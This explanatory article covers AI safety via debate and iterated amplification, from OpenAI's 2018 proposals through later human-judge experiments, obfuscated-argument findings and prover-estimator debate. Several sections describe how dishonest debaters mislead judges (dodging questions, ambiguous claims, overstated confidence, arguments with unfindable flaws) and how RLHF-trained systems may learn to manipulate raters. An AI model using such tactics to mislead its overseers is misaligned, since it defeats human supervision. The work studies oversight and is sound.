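# AI safety via debate and iterated amplification: from OpenAI's 2018 proposals to university experiments with human judges

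## Debate and iterated amplification as OpenAI proposed them in 2018

AI safety via debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check for themselves. OpenAI researchers published debate in May 2018 and iterated amplification in October 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a human judge decides who wins. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the AI system and combines their answers to answer the original question. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly.

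Debate and iterated amplification are both forms of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot check alone. Dario Amodei, an author of both proposals, had already used the term with colleagues in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

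Debate relies on people being able to pick the honest side of an argument they could not have made themselves, while amplification relies on people being able to break hard problems into useful pieces. Neither 2018 paper contains a formal experiment with human participants. OpenAI, New York University, University College London, the University of Buenos Aires and others later ran such experiments.

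### Where human feedback stops working

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much help a person can give. On the easiest tasks, a person can show the system what to do, for instance by labelling images. On others, a person cannot do the task but can recognise success. For example, people can't control a simulated robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip, but they can judge which of two attempts looks more like one. Researchers collect these comparisons, train a model to predict which attempt people will prefer, and then train the system to score well on that model's predictions. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now a common way to tune language models.

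RLHF depends on a person judging the model's work correctly, and on some tasks the person won't. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of designing a transit system, setting economic policy and securing a large computer network. A person can neither do these jobs alone nor take in enough of the situation to grade someone else's work. In some cases the work could be judged by its results, but a transit system takes a decade to show whether it was a good idea, which is far too slow to learn from.

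The usual workaround is a substitute measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. Christiano and colleagues worry that a capable system that strongly optimizes the substitute may learn to make its results look good or to manipulate users into giving high ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the same failure for language models. If the people giving feedback cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

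### The debate game

Irving and his co-authors observe that a person who cannot judge an answer may still be able to judge a criticism of it. The person may miss an error in the criticism, so someone should be able to criticise that too. Debate continues this process until the disputed point is simple enough to settle.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
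3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), and each trains to maximise its chance of winning.

The paper's running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, a flaw the judge had not thought of. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

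The debaters don't mention most of the relevant facts, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperatures. The full case for one destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one branch, which the debaters choose because they expect it to be decisive. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on an astronomical number of possible continuations, but a novice can learn something about a move by watching two excellent players finish one game from that position and counting the score. A debater who switches to a new answer halfway, as Alice would by saying "no, wait, Hawaii", loses because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

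Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". "AI safety via debate" lists three further hopes if the claim holds. The first is that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve by changing only their own), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that ordinary training, in which the system plays against copies of itself as the best Go programs did, can get close to such an equilibrium. The third is that the resulting systems are about as capable as ones trained without safety measures. The paper describes the central claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

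"AI safety via debate" also discusses at length how the method could fail. Judges may believe whatever they believed beforehand, and some arguments need concepts that the judge lacks. Training might cycle, with both debaters learning honesty and forgetting how to expose lies because there are none to expose, until one of them starts lying and wins for a while. Another objection is that rewarding a system for being convincing seems likely to encourage deception. The paper acknowledges this concern but argues that the fixes it considers would make things worse. If both debaters earned a reward for seeming honest, they could agree on a consistent but false story, and neither would point this out to the judge.

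In the original game, no debater has to lie, because each chooses its own answer. In later experiments, researchers nearly always assign one side the wrong answer to see whether the honest side wins. The debate exists to produce a training signal, so once training is over, users can stop after step 2 and take the answer. Because human time is expensive, the OpenAI researchers expected a model of the judge to decide most of the training debates.

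### What debate could settle with a perfect judge

To gauge how much a judge could gain from debate, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a computer program that never makes mistakes and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which questions this judge can settle with different amounts of help, and the answers match known complexity classes.

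Without help, the judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one adviser can show it a proposed solution, it can also answer questions in NP, whose solutions, like a completed sudoku, are easy to check even when they are hard to find. *AI safety via debate* matches P with learning from human demonstrations and NP with learning from human ratings, since a rater has to recognise a good answer but need not produce one.

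When Alice has an opponent, Bob, she makes a statement, he replies, and the judge decides. This covers questions of the form "is there a move for Alice that works against every reply by Bob?", which is a step beyond NP. Each further round adds another step. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it runs. Perfect play at Go with a cap on the number of turns is one example. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

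The paper illustrates the trick by counting primes. Counting all the primes below a very large number x is slow because there are so many candidates, but testing whether one number is prime is fast. Suppose Alice states a count and Bob thinks it is false. The judge makes her also state the count for the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two half counts must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the false part, and they continue until they disagree about a single number.

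For example, Alice might claim that there are seven primes among the numbers from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

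Alice now stands by the claim that 15 is prime. The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 times 5, and gives the win to Bob. The only other thing the judge has checked is that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it. Four halvings were enough for 16 numbers, and 30 are enough for about a billion. If Alice had said six at the start, Bob could not have won, because every part he could challenge would have been correct.

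Irving and colleagues call the PSPACE result an analogy, and it is far from real debates because it assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Alice must know how many primes lie in each range, and the rules of the game cannot give her that knowledge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) addresses this gap. It argues that the theorem does not guarantee that people could supervise any system that solves PSPACE problems, because what a system can learn from the judge's signal is a separate question, which should be central to the theory.

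The halving trick also works only if the dispute can be narrowed to a single false step. The 2018 paper describes a case where this fails, the simulation of a random process. Alice can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the end result is extremely improbable, and Bob has no one false step to point to. OpenAI later found a related problem in debates between people, where some long arguments had a flaw that even the honest debater could not find.

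Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) is about what else a judge takes away from a debate. A protocol can produce the correct decision from accurate statements alone, but the debaters may still have framed the evidence to influence what the judge thinks next.

### The test on handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 could not hold a debate, so the researchers built one without language, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters see an image that the judge can't see. One must argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each first names a digit, and then they take turns revealing one pixel to the judge, four or six in total. They can't lie about a pixel, but the one arguing for the false digit can pick pixels that mislead the judge.

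No people took part in the experiment, and the judge was an image classifier trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random non-black pixels. The judge alone named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of the test images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. *AI safety via debate* (2018), the OpenAI blog post that accompanied the paper, explains this with the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that prove the truth than pixels that prove a lie.

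The headline comparison favors debate, however, because the classifier alone had to choose among ten digits, while in the debate it only had to say which of two named digits fitted the pixels better. The liar could pick the most promising of the nine false digits, which offsets part of this advantage but not obviously all of it. The paper also reports results for a harder version, in which the liar does not commit to a digit in advance and wins if the judge picks any of the nine wrong digits. That comparison is closer to like-for-like, and the gains are smaller.

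| Pixels shown | Classifier alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit first | Debate, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Debate adds 11 to 15 points on the stricter reading and 30 to 37 on the generous one. Irving and colleagues conclude from this difference that a liar who must name the lie at the start can't adapt it to the honest side's moves, and that this restriction is part of why a short debate can work.

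Moving second also helps. With six pixels and no named digit, the honest side won 81.5% of games when the liar opened and 67.4% when the honest side opened. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, later proved that this advantage holds generally in a simplified version of the pixel game, where the world is a list of features, each argument reveals one of them, and the judge updates perfectly on each. They also proved that a debate of N rounds reaches the truth if the answer depends on no more than N features, because the honest debater can reveal all of the relevant features without any cooperation. The guarantee no longer holds when the answer depends on more than N features, which is the situation debate is meant for.

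The experiment involved no people, and its debaters did not learn. They were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge while doing so. The results show how the game turns out under strong play, but give little evidence about whether a system in training would learn to play that way. The authors had also put up a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and had played the game informally.

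Debate is meant for systems that reason better than the judge, but in 2018 such systems hardly existed outside board games. In their experiment with digits, Irving and colleagues therefore gave the debaters more information instead, by hiding an image from the judge. Researchers call this information asymmetry, and many later experiments create it by hiding a text. This substitute for better reasoning is convenient but possibly misleading. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) object that the eventual gap between people and AI systems will include mathematical and logical reasoning, and that a judge who hasn't read something is a poor model of a judge who couldn't follow it.

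### Iterated amplification

Amplification approaches the same problem without an opponent. Christiano and colleagues describe a person, H, and a model in training, X. If X learned only from answers H wrote alone, it could at best become as good as H. H therefore consults several copies of X. Given a question, H thinks of a subquestion that would help, a copy of X answers it, H asks another, and after a few of these H writes the final answer. Together, H and the copies form the amplified system, which X learns to imitate.

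At first the copies of X answer at random and don't help H. But H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to answer those. H can then use X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. H working with copies of X should always do a little better than X alone, and X keeps learning to match that performance. If everything goes well, the resulting model approximates what an enormous team of copies of H would conclude, without anyone having to assemble that team.

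Having a real person answer every training question this way would take far too long, so the authors add a third part, H', a model that learns to predict what H does. H' has less to learn than X, because it needs to know only how to split questions and combine answers. Training consists of four processes that run side by side:

1. H answers sampled questions with the help of X, and the program records each subquestion and each final answer.
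2. H' trains on those records to predict H's choices.
3. H' takes H's place and, again with the help of X, answers many more questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

Iterated amplification is useful only if people can split real problems into smaller ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the method, assumes that a person can identify the smaller pieces that make up a given piece of a task, and can do the smallest pieces. Defending a computer network, for example, might split into handling attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and interactions between the two. At the lowest level, a person would decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

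Christiano and colleagues defend the assumption by comparing X to a workforce. Organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of X are easier to organise than employees because they have no office politics and can work one after another. The collaboration need not be efficient, since X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. This seems right, but it leaves open whether some important tasks can't be divided because one agent has to understand the whole problem. On such tasks, a team would do no better than one member.

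The experiments could not settle that because they included no such tasks. The authors chose five problems with known solutions and pretended not to know the solutions.

| Task | What X has to answer | Splits requested from H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 64 repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a chain of 64 definitions | 6,000 |
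| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which tree in a forest of 64 points contains a given point | 20,000 |

Permutation powering is an example of splitting a question. To find where an item lands after ten shuffles, H asks where it lands after five, then where an item starting from that position lands after five more. Each of those questions is split again, down to a single shuffle, which H can look up.

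On all five tasks, X learned nearly as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. It needed much less supervision. H supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 splits per task, while direct training took tens of millions of correct examples. Because X learns from a target that its own answers help to make, its early errors could have compounded, but they did not.

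But H in these experiments was a hand-coded algorithm that split each problem using a correct method the authors had worked out. They write that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a model could learn the messier splits that people would produce. They also expect realistic tasks to need many more examples from H.

Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they treat the two as closely related. Both cover a huge tree of considerations while the person sees only a small part of it, and in theory both can answer any question in PSPACE, debate through games and amplification through recursion. In debate, a strong AI system has every incentive to find the weak point in an argument. In amplification, the person, or a model that imitates the person, has to think of the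 right question to ask, which may be harder. In the holiday example, a two-round debate finds the best destination if the judge can compare any two, but amplification has to work through all the candidates by repeated splitting. Training the questioner to find the answerer's mistakes would remove this disadvantage, but would also make amplification much more like debate.

### What later experiments compare debate with

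Most later studies report judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. With two candidate answers, guessing gives 50%. A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without knowing how accurate the same judge would have been with another method, and the choice of that method has mattered about as much as the debates.

The simplest comparison is the unaided baseline, in which the judge sees only the question and the candidate answers. Some researchers call it the naive condition, and Kenton and colleagues call it direct question answering. When the answer lies in a text the judge can't see, baseline accuracy is close to 50% by design, so almost any information will improve on it. When nothing is hidden, baseline accuracy can be high and hard to improve on. Studies with a hidden text often also report the accuracy of a judge who can read it, as an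 upper reference point.

Sandwiching is a more general method for such tests. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces the idea back to a 2019 paper by Irving and Amanda Askell. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then check the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) sets out a research programme based on sandwiching. Most debate studies use an answer key instead of experts.

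Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy at New York University in 2023 as a comparison for debate. One adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge can ask questions. The experimenters assign the answer by coin flip, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time.

If a consultant argues for the right answer on 50 of 100 questions and for the wrong answer on the other 50, a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, however clever the consultant is. A judge who believes the consultant 70% of the time regardless of the facts also scores 50%, with 35 correct answers from the first group and 15 from the second. The score rises above 50% only if the judge believes the consultant more often when the consultant is right than when the consultant is wrong. For example, a judge who believes the consultant 90% of the time on the first group and 40% of the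 time on the second gets 45 and 30 answers correct, or 75%.

In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use an AI assistant. If it chooses the right answer on 90 of 100 questions, a judge who always believes it scores 90%. The same judge would average 50% if a coin flip decided which answer the consultant defended, so the 40 extra points come entirely from letting the consultant choose.

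Michael and colleagues assigned the adviser's side by coin flip for two reasons. They wanted a worst case of RLHF, in which the adviser actively tries to mislead the judge on half of the questions, and they wanted both answers to be equally likely at the outset, as they are in a debate with assigned sides. Kenton and colleagues use the same design but concede that it is probably a weak baseline for debate to beat. A win over consultancy therefore shows that an opponent protects the judge against an adviser who may be lying. Testing whether debate beats a mostly reliable adviser, or no adviser, requires a different comparison.

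If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the benefit could come from hearing the case for both answers, from the rebuttals, or from both. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these effects with double consultancy, in which the judge reads an argument from one consultant for each answer and neither consultant responds to the other. Any remaining advantage for debate would then come from the rebuttals.

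## OpenAI's own debates between people, 2018 to 2020

OpenAI's first debates between people took place on the prototype website that accompanied the 2018 paper. The website shows a photograph of a cat or a dog to two debaters but not to the judge. One debater argues for the true animal and the other for the false one. They write to the judge and draw rectangles on the photograph, and the judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater may reveal one pixel per game and cannot lie about it. Irving and colleagues advise assigning the sides at random, because if the debaters chose their own sides, both might tell the truth out of habit.

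In the paper's example, Alice says truthfully that the photograph shows a cat and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob has to argue for a dog, so he can't concede the eye and says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. Bob then has to invent something about those spots too, and the argument continues until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. The pixel is useful mostly as a threat, because if Alice states a pixel's colour and Bob does not use his own pixel to refute her, he has in effect admitted that she is right.

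Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it "extremely difficult to lie" once the players knew what they were doing. They left formal trials to later work. They also conceded that someone could accept the result for cats and dogs and still doubt that debate would work on hard moral questions.

The honest player's advantage may not carry over to AI debaters, even in the cat-and-dog game. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a judge can ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details of the photograph as possible. The honest player can read the details off the photograph, while the liar has to invent them quickly. An AI system could invent them without hesitating, so honest wins that depend on human hesitation are no evidence about AI debaters.

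### The call for social scientists

In their essay in the online journal *Distill*, Irving and Askell argue that debate magnifies the judge's existing tendencies. If judges change their minds when someone exposes a bias, debate could produce answers less biased than their own. But debaters will learn to appeal to a bias if the judge enjoys having it confirmed. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only when judging ability is above some threshold. They call this an intuition, and they did not know whether people are above the threshold.

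That is a question about people, so researchers could study it before AI systems were able to debate, by having people play both the debaters and the judge. Irving and Askell thought machine learning researchers lacked the training to design such experiments, and they asked psychologists, economists, political scientists and others to help.

Suitable tasks are hard to find. The experimenters must know the right answer, but a wrong answer has to look plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, who must still be able to check some facts. The full argument should be too long for one debater to write out, and tone or delay should not reveal which debater is lying. The cat-or-dog task meets most of these conditions, but it is unrealistic, and liars do reveal themselves. Irving and Askell suggest having two experts debate a question from their own field in front of a layperson.

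OpenAI researchers informally tried a debate with a layperson as judge on a question from theoretical computer science, whether two complexity classes, P and BPP, are probably equal. (BPP contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly if it may flip coins and make occasional errors.) To hide signs of lying, the debaters wrote a transcript with little input from the layperson and then showed it to other judges. Even the layperson who had been present picked the liar. This judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout.

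Irving and Askell's essay proposes experiments on how well untrained people judge debates, whether a test can identify good judges, whether training helps, whether skill at judging one subject carries over to another, and whether teams do better than individuals. The model for these experiments is the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals and that brief training still helped a year or more later. Irving and Askell also propose testing debate on known biases. In one earlier study, researchers sent out about 5,000 job applications under White-sounding or African American-sounding names, and employers responded at different rates depending on the name. Irving and Askell ask whether a few steps of debate would reduce that difference.

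Irving and Askell add that the experiment has to show that the *winning* strategy is honest. Even if honest debaters beat people picked at random, they might still lose to more practised liars, so the debaters need training and competition. In OpenAI's announcement of the essay, Irving and Askell wrote that the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists.

### Physics puzzles and the ways liars won

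In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving ran debates between people at OpenAI. At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. It would then compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who had seen no arguments and people who had read one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The second comparison resembles the later consultancy setup, though the reader could not ask questions.

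The team gave up this plan, partly because Mechanical Turk workers tend to rush, but mainly because debates still failed with clever, motivated judges who questioned the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. The researchers then set a simpler target, that judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and that dishonest answers should feel clearly disadvantaged to everyone taking part. This let them learn from a handful of debates, but the work produced a list of failures and fixes, with no measured gain over a baseline.

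Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that require careful conceptual thinking but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (it stays the same). The debaters were researchers and paid contractors. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that the team later screened online workers to serve as judges, accepting only those who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement kept the puzzles hard for the judges.

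In free-form debates, liars dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team responded with structured debate, in which each side makes a few claims, the other side objects to some of them, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round. Each round is narrower than the one before, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

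Narrowing the debate exposed another trick, because a short claim taken out of context is often ambiguous. Suppose the liar says there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar supports this by claiming that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The liar lists 2, 3 and 5 if the honest debater challenges the first claim, or 5 and 7 if the honest debater challenges the second. Each claim is defensible under some reading of "between", but the total counts 5 twice.

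The remedy was cross-examination, which lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy does not know which part of the argument came under attack. If the copy says that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the second claim is false. If it says the range includes 5, the two ranges overlap and the addition fails. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In human debates, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer in place of a copy.

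Cross-examination also strengthens the 2018 theoretical result, which covered problems in PSPACE. With it, a perfect judge could settle problems in NEXP, a class believed to be larger, where a written solution may be exponentially long.

Barnes and Christiano list several more repairs.

| How the dishonest side could win | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Making claims that are each true but together mislead | The honest side can make the overall implication the subject of the next round |
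| Raising the same question repeatedly so that the debate never ends | A debater pays a small part of their score to choose the next subject |
| Overstating confidence | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, and no longer for wins |
| Relying on two claims that cannot both be true, when nobody knows which is false | Debaters give the probability of each claim assuming that the earlier ones are true |

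As an example of the third row, suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the liar says 99.99%. In 98 of 100 such cases, the claim turns out true and the liar's number looks better. A system trained only to win would therefore learn to exaggerate.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The team found no fix for one failure. In a debate about water squirting from pipes, Barnes played both sides. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the dishonest argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and came to think a dishonest debater could produce it almost at will.

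In a variant of their own example, Alice claims that 91 is prime. It is 7 times 13, but here it stands in for a number far too large for either debater to factor. Both can still quickly test whether the number is prime without finding its factors, so both know that Alice is lying.

1. Alice argues that no number from 2 to 5 divides 91 and that no number from 6 to 9 does. If both claims were true, 91 would be prime, because a number below 100 that is not prime must have a factor below 10.
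2. Bob knows that one of the claims is false but not which, so he has to guess.
3. Alice splits the claim he picked into two, and Bob guesses again.
4. After three guesses one number is left. The judge divides 91 by it.

Bob wins only if he ends up at 7, which happens one time in eight. In the prime-counting game of the 2018 paper, Bob knew the true count for every range, so he could always pick the false half. Here he has to guess, and his chance of winning falls as the argument gets longer. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Narrowing its possible factors to one by repeated halving would take about a thousand rounds, so Bob would practically never win by guessing.

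Letting Bob win by saying "there is a mistake in there somewhere" doesn't solve the problem, because a liar can say that about a correct argument too. When Bob proves that 91 is not prime by explaining why the quick test works, Alice can insist that one of his steps must be wrong, though she can't tell which. In both cases the judge sees one debater defend a long argument and the other doubt it. The steps that the judge checks are always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one. The judge can therefore either trust long arguments, which lets liars win with obfuscated ones, or distrust them, which makes many true answers lose.

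Barnes and Christiano didn't think that factoring itself would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. The physics puzzles worried them more. They believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied by repeatedly choosing a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The honest arguments looked similar to the obfuscated ones. Two honest argument trees had around 30 claims each even though they had expanded them less than halfway, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the smallest claims. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

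Obfuscated arguments undermine the 2018 paper's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because an obfuscated lie is easy to construct and can be practically impossible to refute. The earlier theorems avoid this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that realistic debaters can support only conclusions they have enough computing power to verify themselves, which is much less than PSPACE. They call the original hope "overly optimistic". Amplification has a similar problem, because a person may split a question into pieces that the model can't answer, and the wrong result then looks like a right one unless somebody checks the whole tree of subquestions.

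The evidence for this conclusion is limited, because a small group produced these arguments and had not systematically checked whether other physics experts could find the flaws. The examples do show that an honest expert can know an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error, and that was enough to show that the theory needed to be revised.

### Writing out the whole argument

Requiring debaters to write out every step can stop a liar from hiding a flaw in unstated ones. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that this can work with very little human effort. One debater writes out the complete reasoning, the other names the step they dispute, and a person checks only that step. The honest debater needs to do little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

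In one of OpenAI's examples, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study she considers flawed. People may disagree with that decision, so Alice must predict what share of human raters would agree with her, such as three quarters. If Bob disputes the step, raters vote, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

The proof assumes that both debaters can predict human judgements accurately on any question. It also assumes that if people's answers to every question shifted by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer would shift by at most some fixed number K of points. The number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the argument, but it does grow with the square of K. Even when K is 1, the protocol as written takes millions of samples to check one disputed step, though constants in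 such proofs are usually far larger than necessary.

The method covers only reasoning that a person could check in full, given enough time. It therefore loses the original appeal of debate, which was that people could judge arguments too large for anyone to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens if people answer some of the questions wrongly. Their model allows for random disagreement between raters, but it treats a mistake that most raters share as the correct judgement.

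### Putting a probability on each claim

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the large unwritten argument but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns points if she is right and loses points if she is wrong. In the middle rounds, the scoring checks whether Bob's probabilities agree with those he gave a round earlier. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim.

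In the example with 91, Bob starts by saying that the number is almost certainly not prime, so Alice earns almost nothing for her opening claim. He then gives each half of the range a 1/2 chance of containing no factor, each quarter 3/4 and each single number 7/8. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice can gain only in the last round. If she says that 7/8 is too low, she gains 1/8 when the last number is not a factor and loses 7/8 when it is. Over many such numbers whose factors she can't locate, she breaks even, because she gains 1/8 seven times for each time she loses 7/8. Under the old rules, she would have won seven debates out of eight.

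Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't reliably fault, using computation comparable to hers. The extra computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so Alice can make only a few at a time. An honest Alice can beat any Bob because the points at stake rise each round. If Bob lies early, he eventually has to contradict himself or the human judge, and by then the penalty exceeds everything he has gained.

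The guarantee for an honest Alice holds only if she knows the correct answer to every subclaim in her argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, they remain a majority even if a tenth of all the studies turn out to have serious flaws. A chain of ten steps that must all hold is more fragile, since ten errors of 1% can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion is false. The protocol saves work over reading the full argument only if some argument for the truth is much more stable than such a chain. When no stable argument exists, Alice loses even if she is right. This is a deliberate tradeoff, because the protocol can't tell true fragile arguments from false ones.

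An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the theorem's main proof fail. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected definition.

Barnes thinks the paper's title overstates its result. In a discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, she praised the mathematics but said that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and that the protocol does not solve her original examples. She wrote that it was always possible to keep liars from winning by rejecting every suspicious argument, and that the difficulty was doing so without rejecting honest ones. She also acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have chosen the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with her main point.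 He and Brown-Cohen can prove that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth. They don't know how often that happens in practice, or whether a judge given three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

Both theories treat the human answer at the end as the standard of truth. A commenter asked what would happen if people always rated unpleasant claims as improbable, since Alice chooses the claims and could exploit this. Irving replied that a systematic bias can make the result wrong even if people examine every branch of the argument, rather than the shortened version used in debate. He called this a big issue that needs more work. Barnes wanted experiments to test whether well-informed, trained judges who engage deeply reach the right answer very reliably. She argued that showing a statistically significant gain over a baseline takes many debates,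 so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving thought that later scalable oversight experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, and that Barnes's high standard had set her own experiments apart from some of them.

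## Amplification tried with people: splitting hard tasks into small ones

The 2018 amplification experiments left open whether people can split a hard problem into pieces that others can solve without seeing the rest. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, began testing this the same year under the name factored cognition. In a July progress update, Ought (2018) said it wanted to find out whether individuals who "don't know the big picture" could each do a small part of the thinking and together answer a difficult question. People played nearly every role in Ought's experiments.

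### Reading questions and a programming relay

Ought's first trials used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A web app called Mosaic showed each participant a single question, usually for 90 seconds. The participant could answer it or write subquestions, which the app passed to other people. Once they had answered, the app returned to the original question. In its December update, Ought (2018) reported seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including time discussing strategy.

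Questions that one person can answer in 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Since a session lasted an hour, the participants finished only a few of the questions they started. Ought's staff thought the same people could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, and wrote that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". They also suspected these questions did not test the hardest part of the problem. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought planned to restrict how much each person could read and write instead.

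In a parallel experiment, Ought let people choose how to divide the work. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe it in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. They recruited 103 volunteer programmers to solve puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed over to someone who had not seen the problem. The players spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

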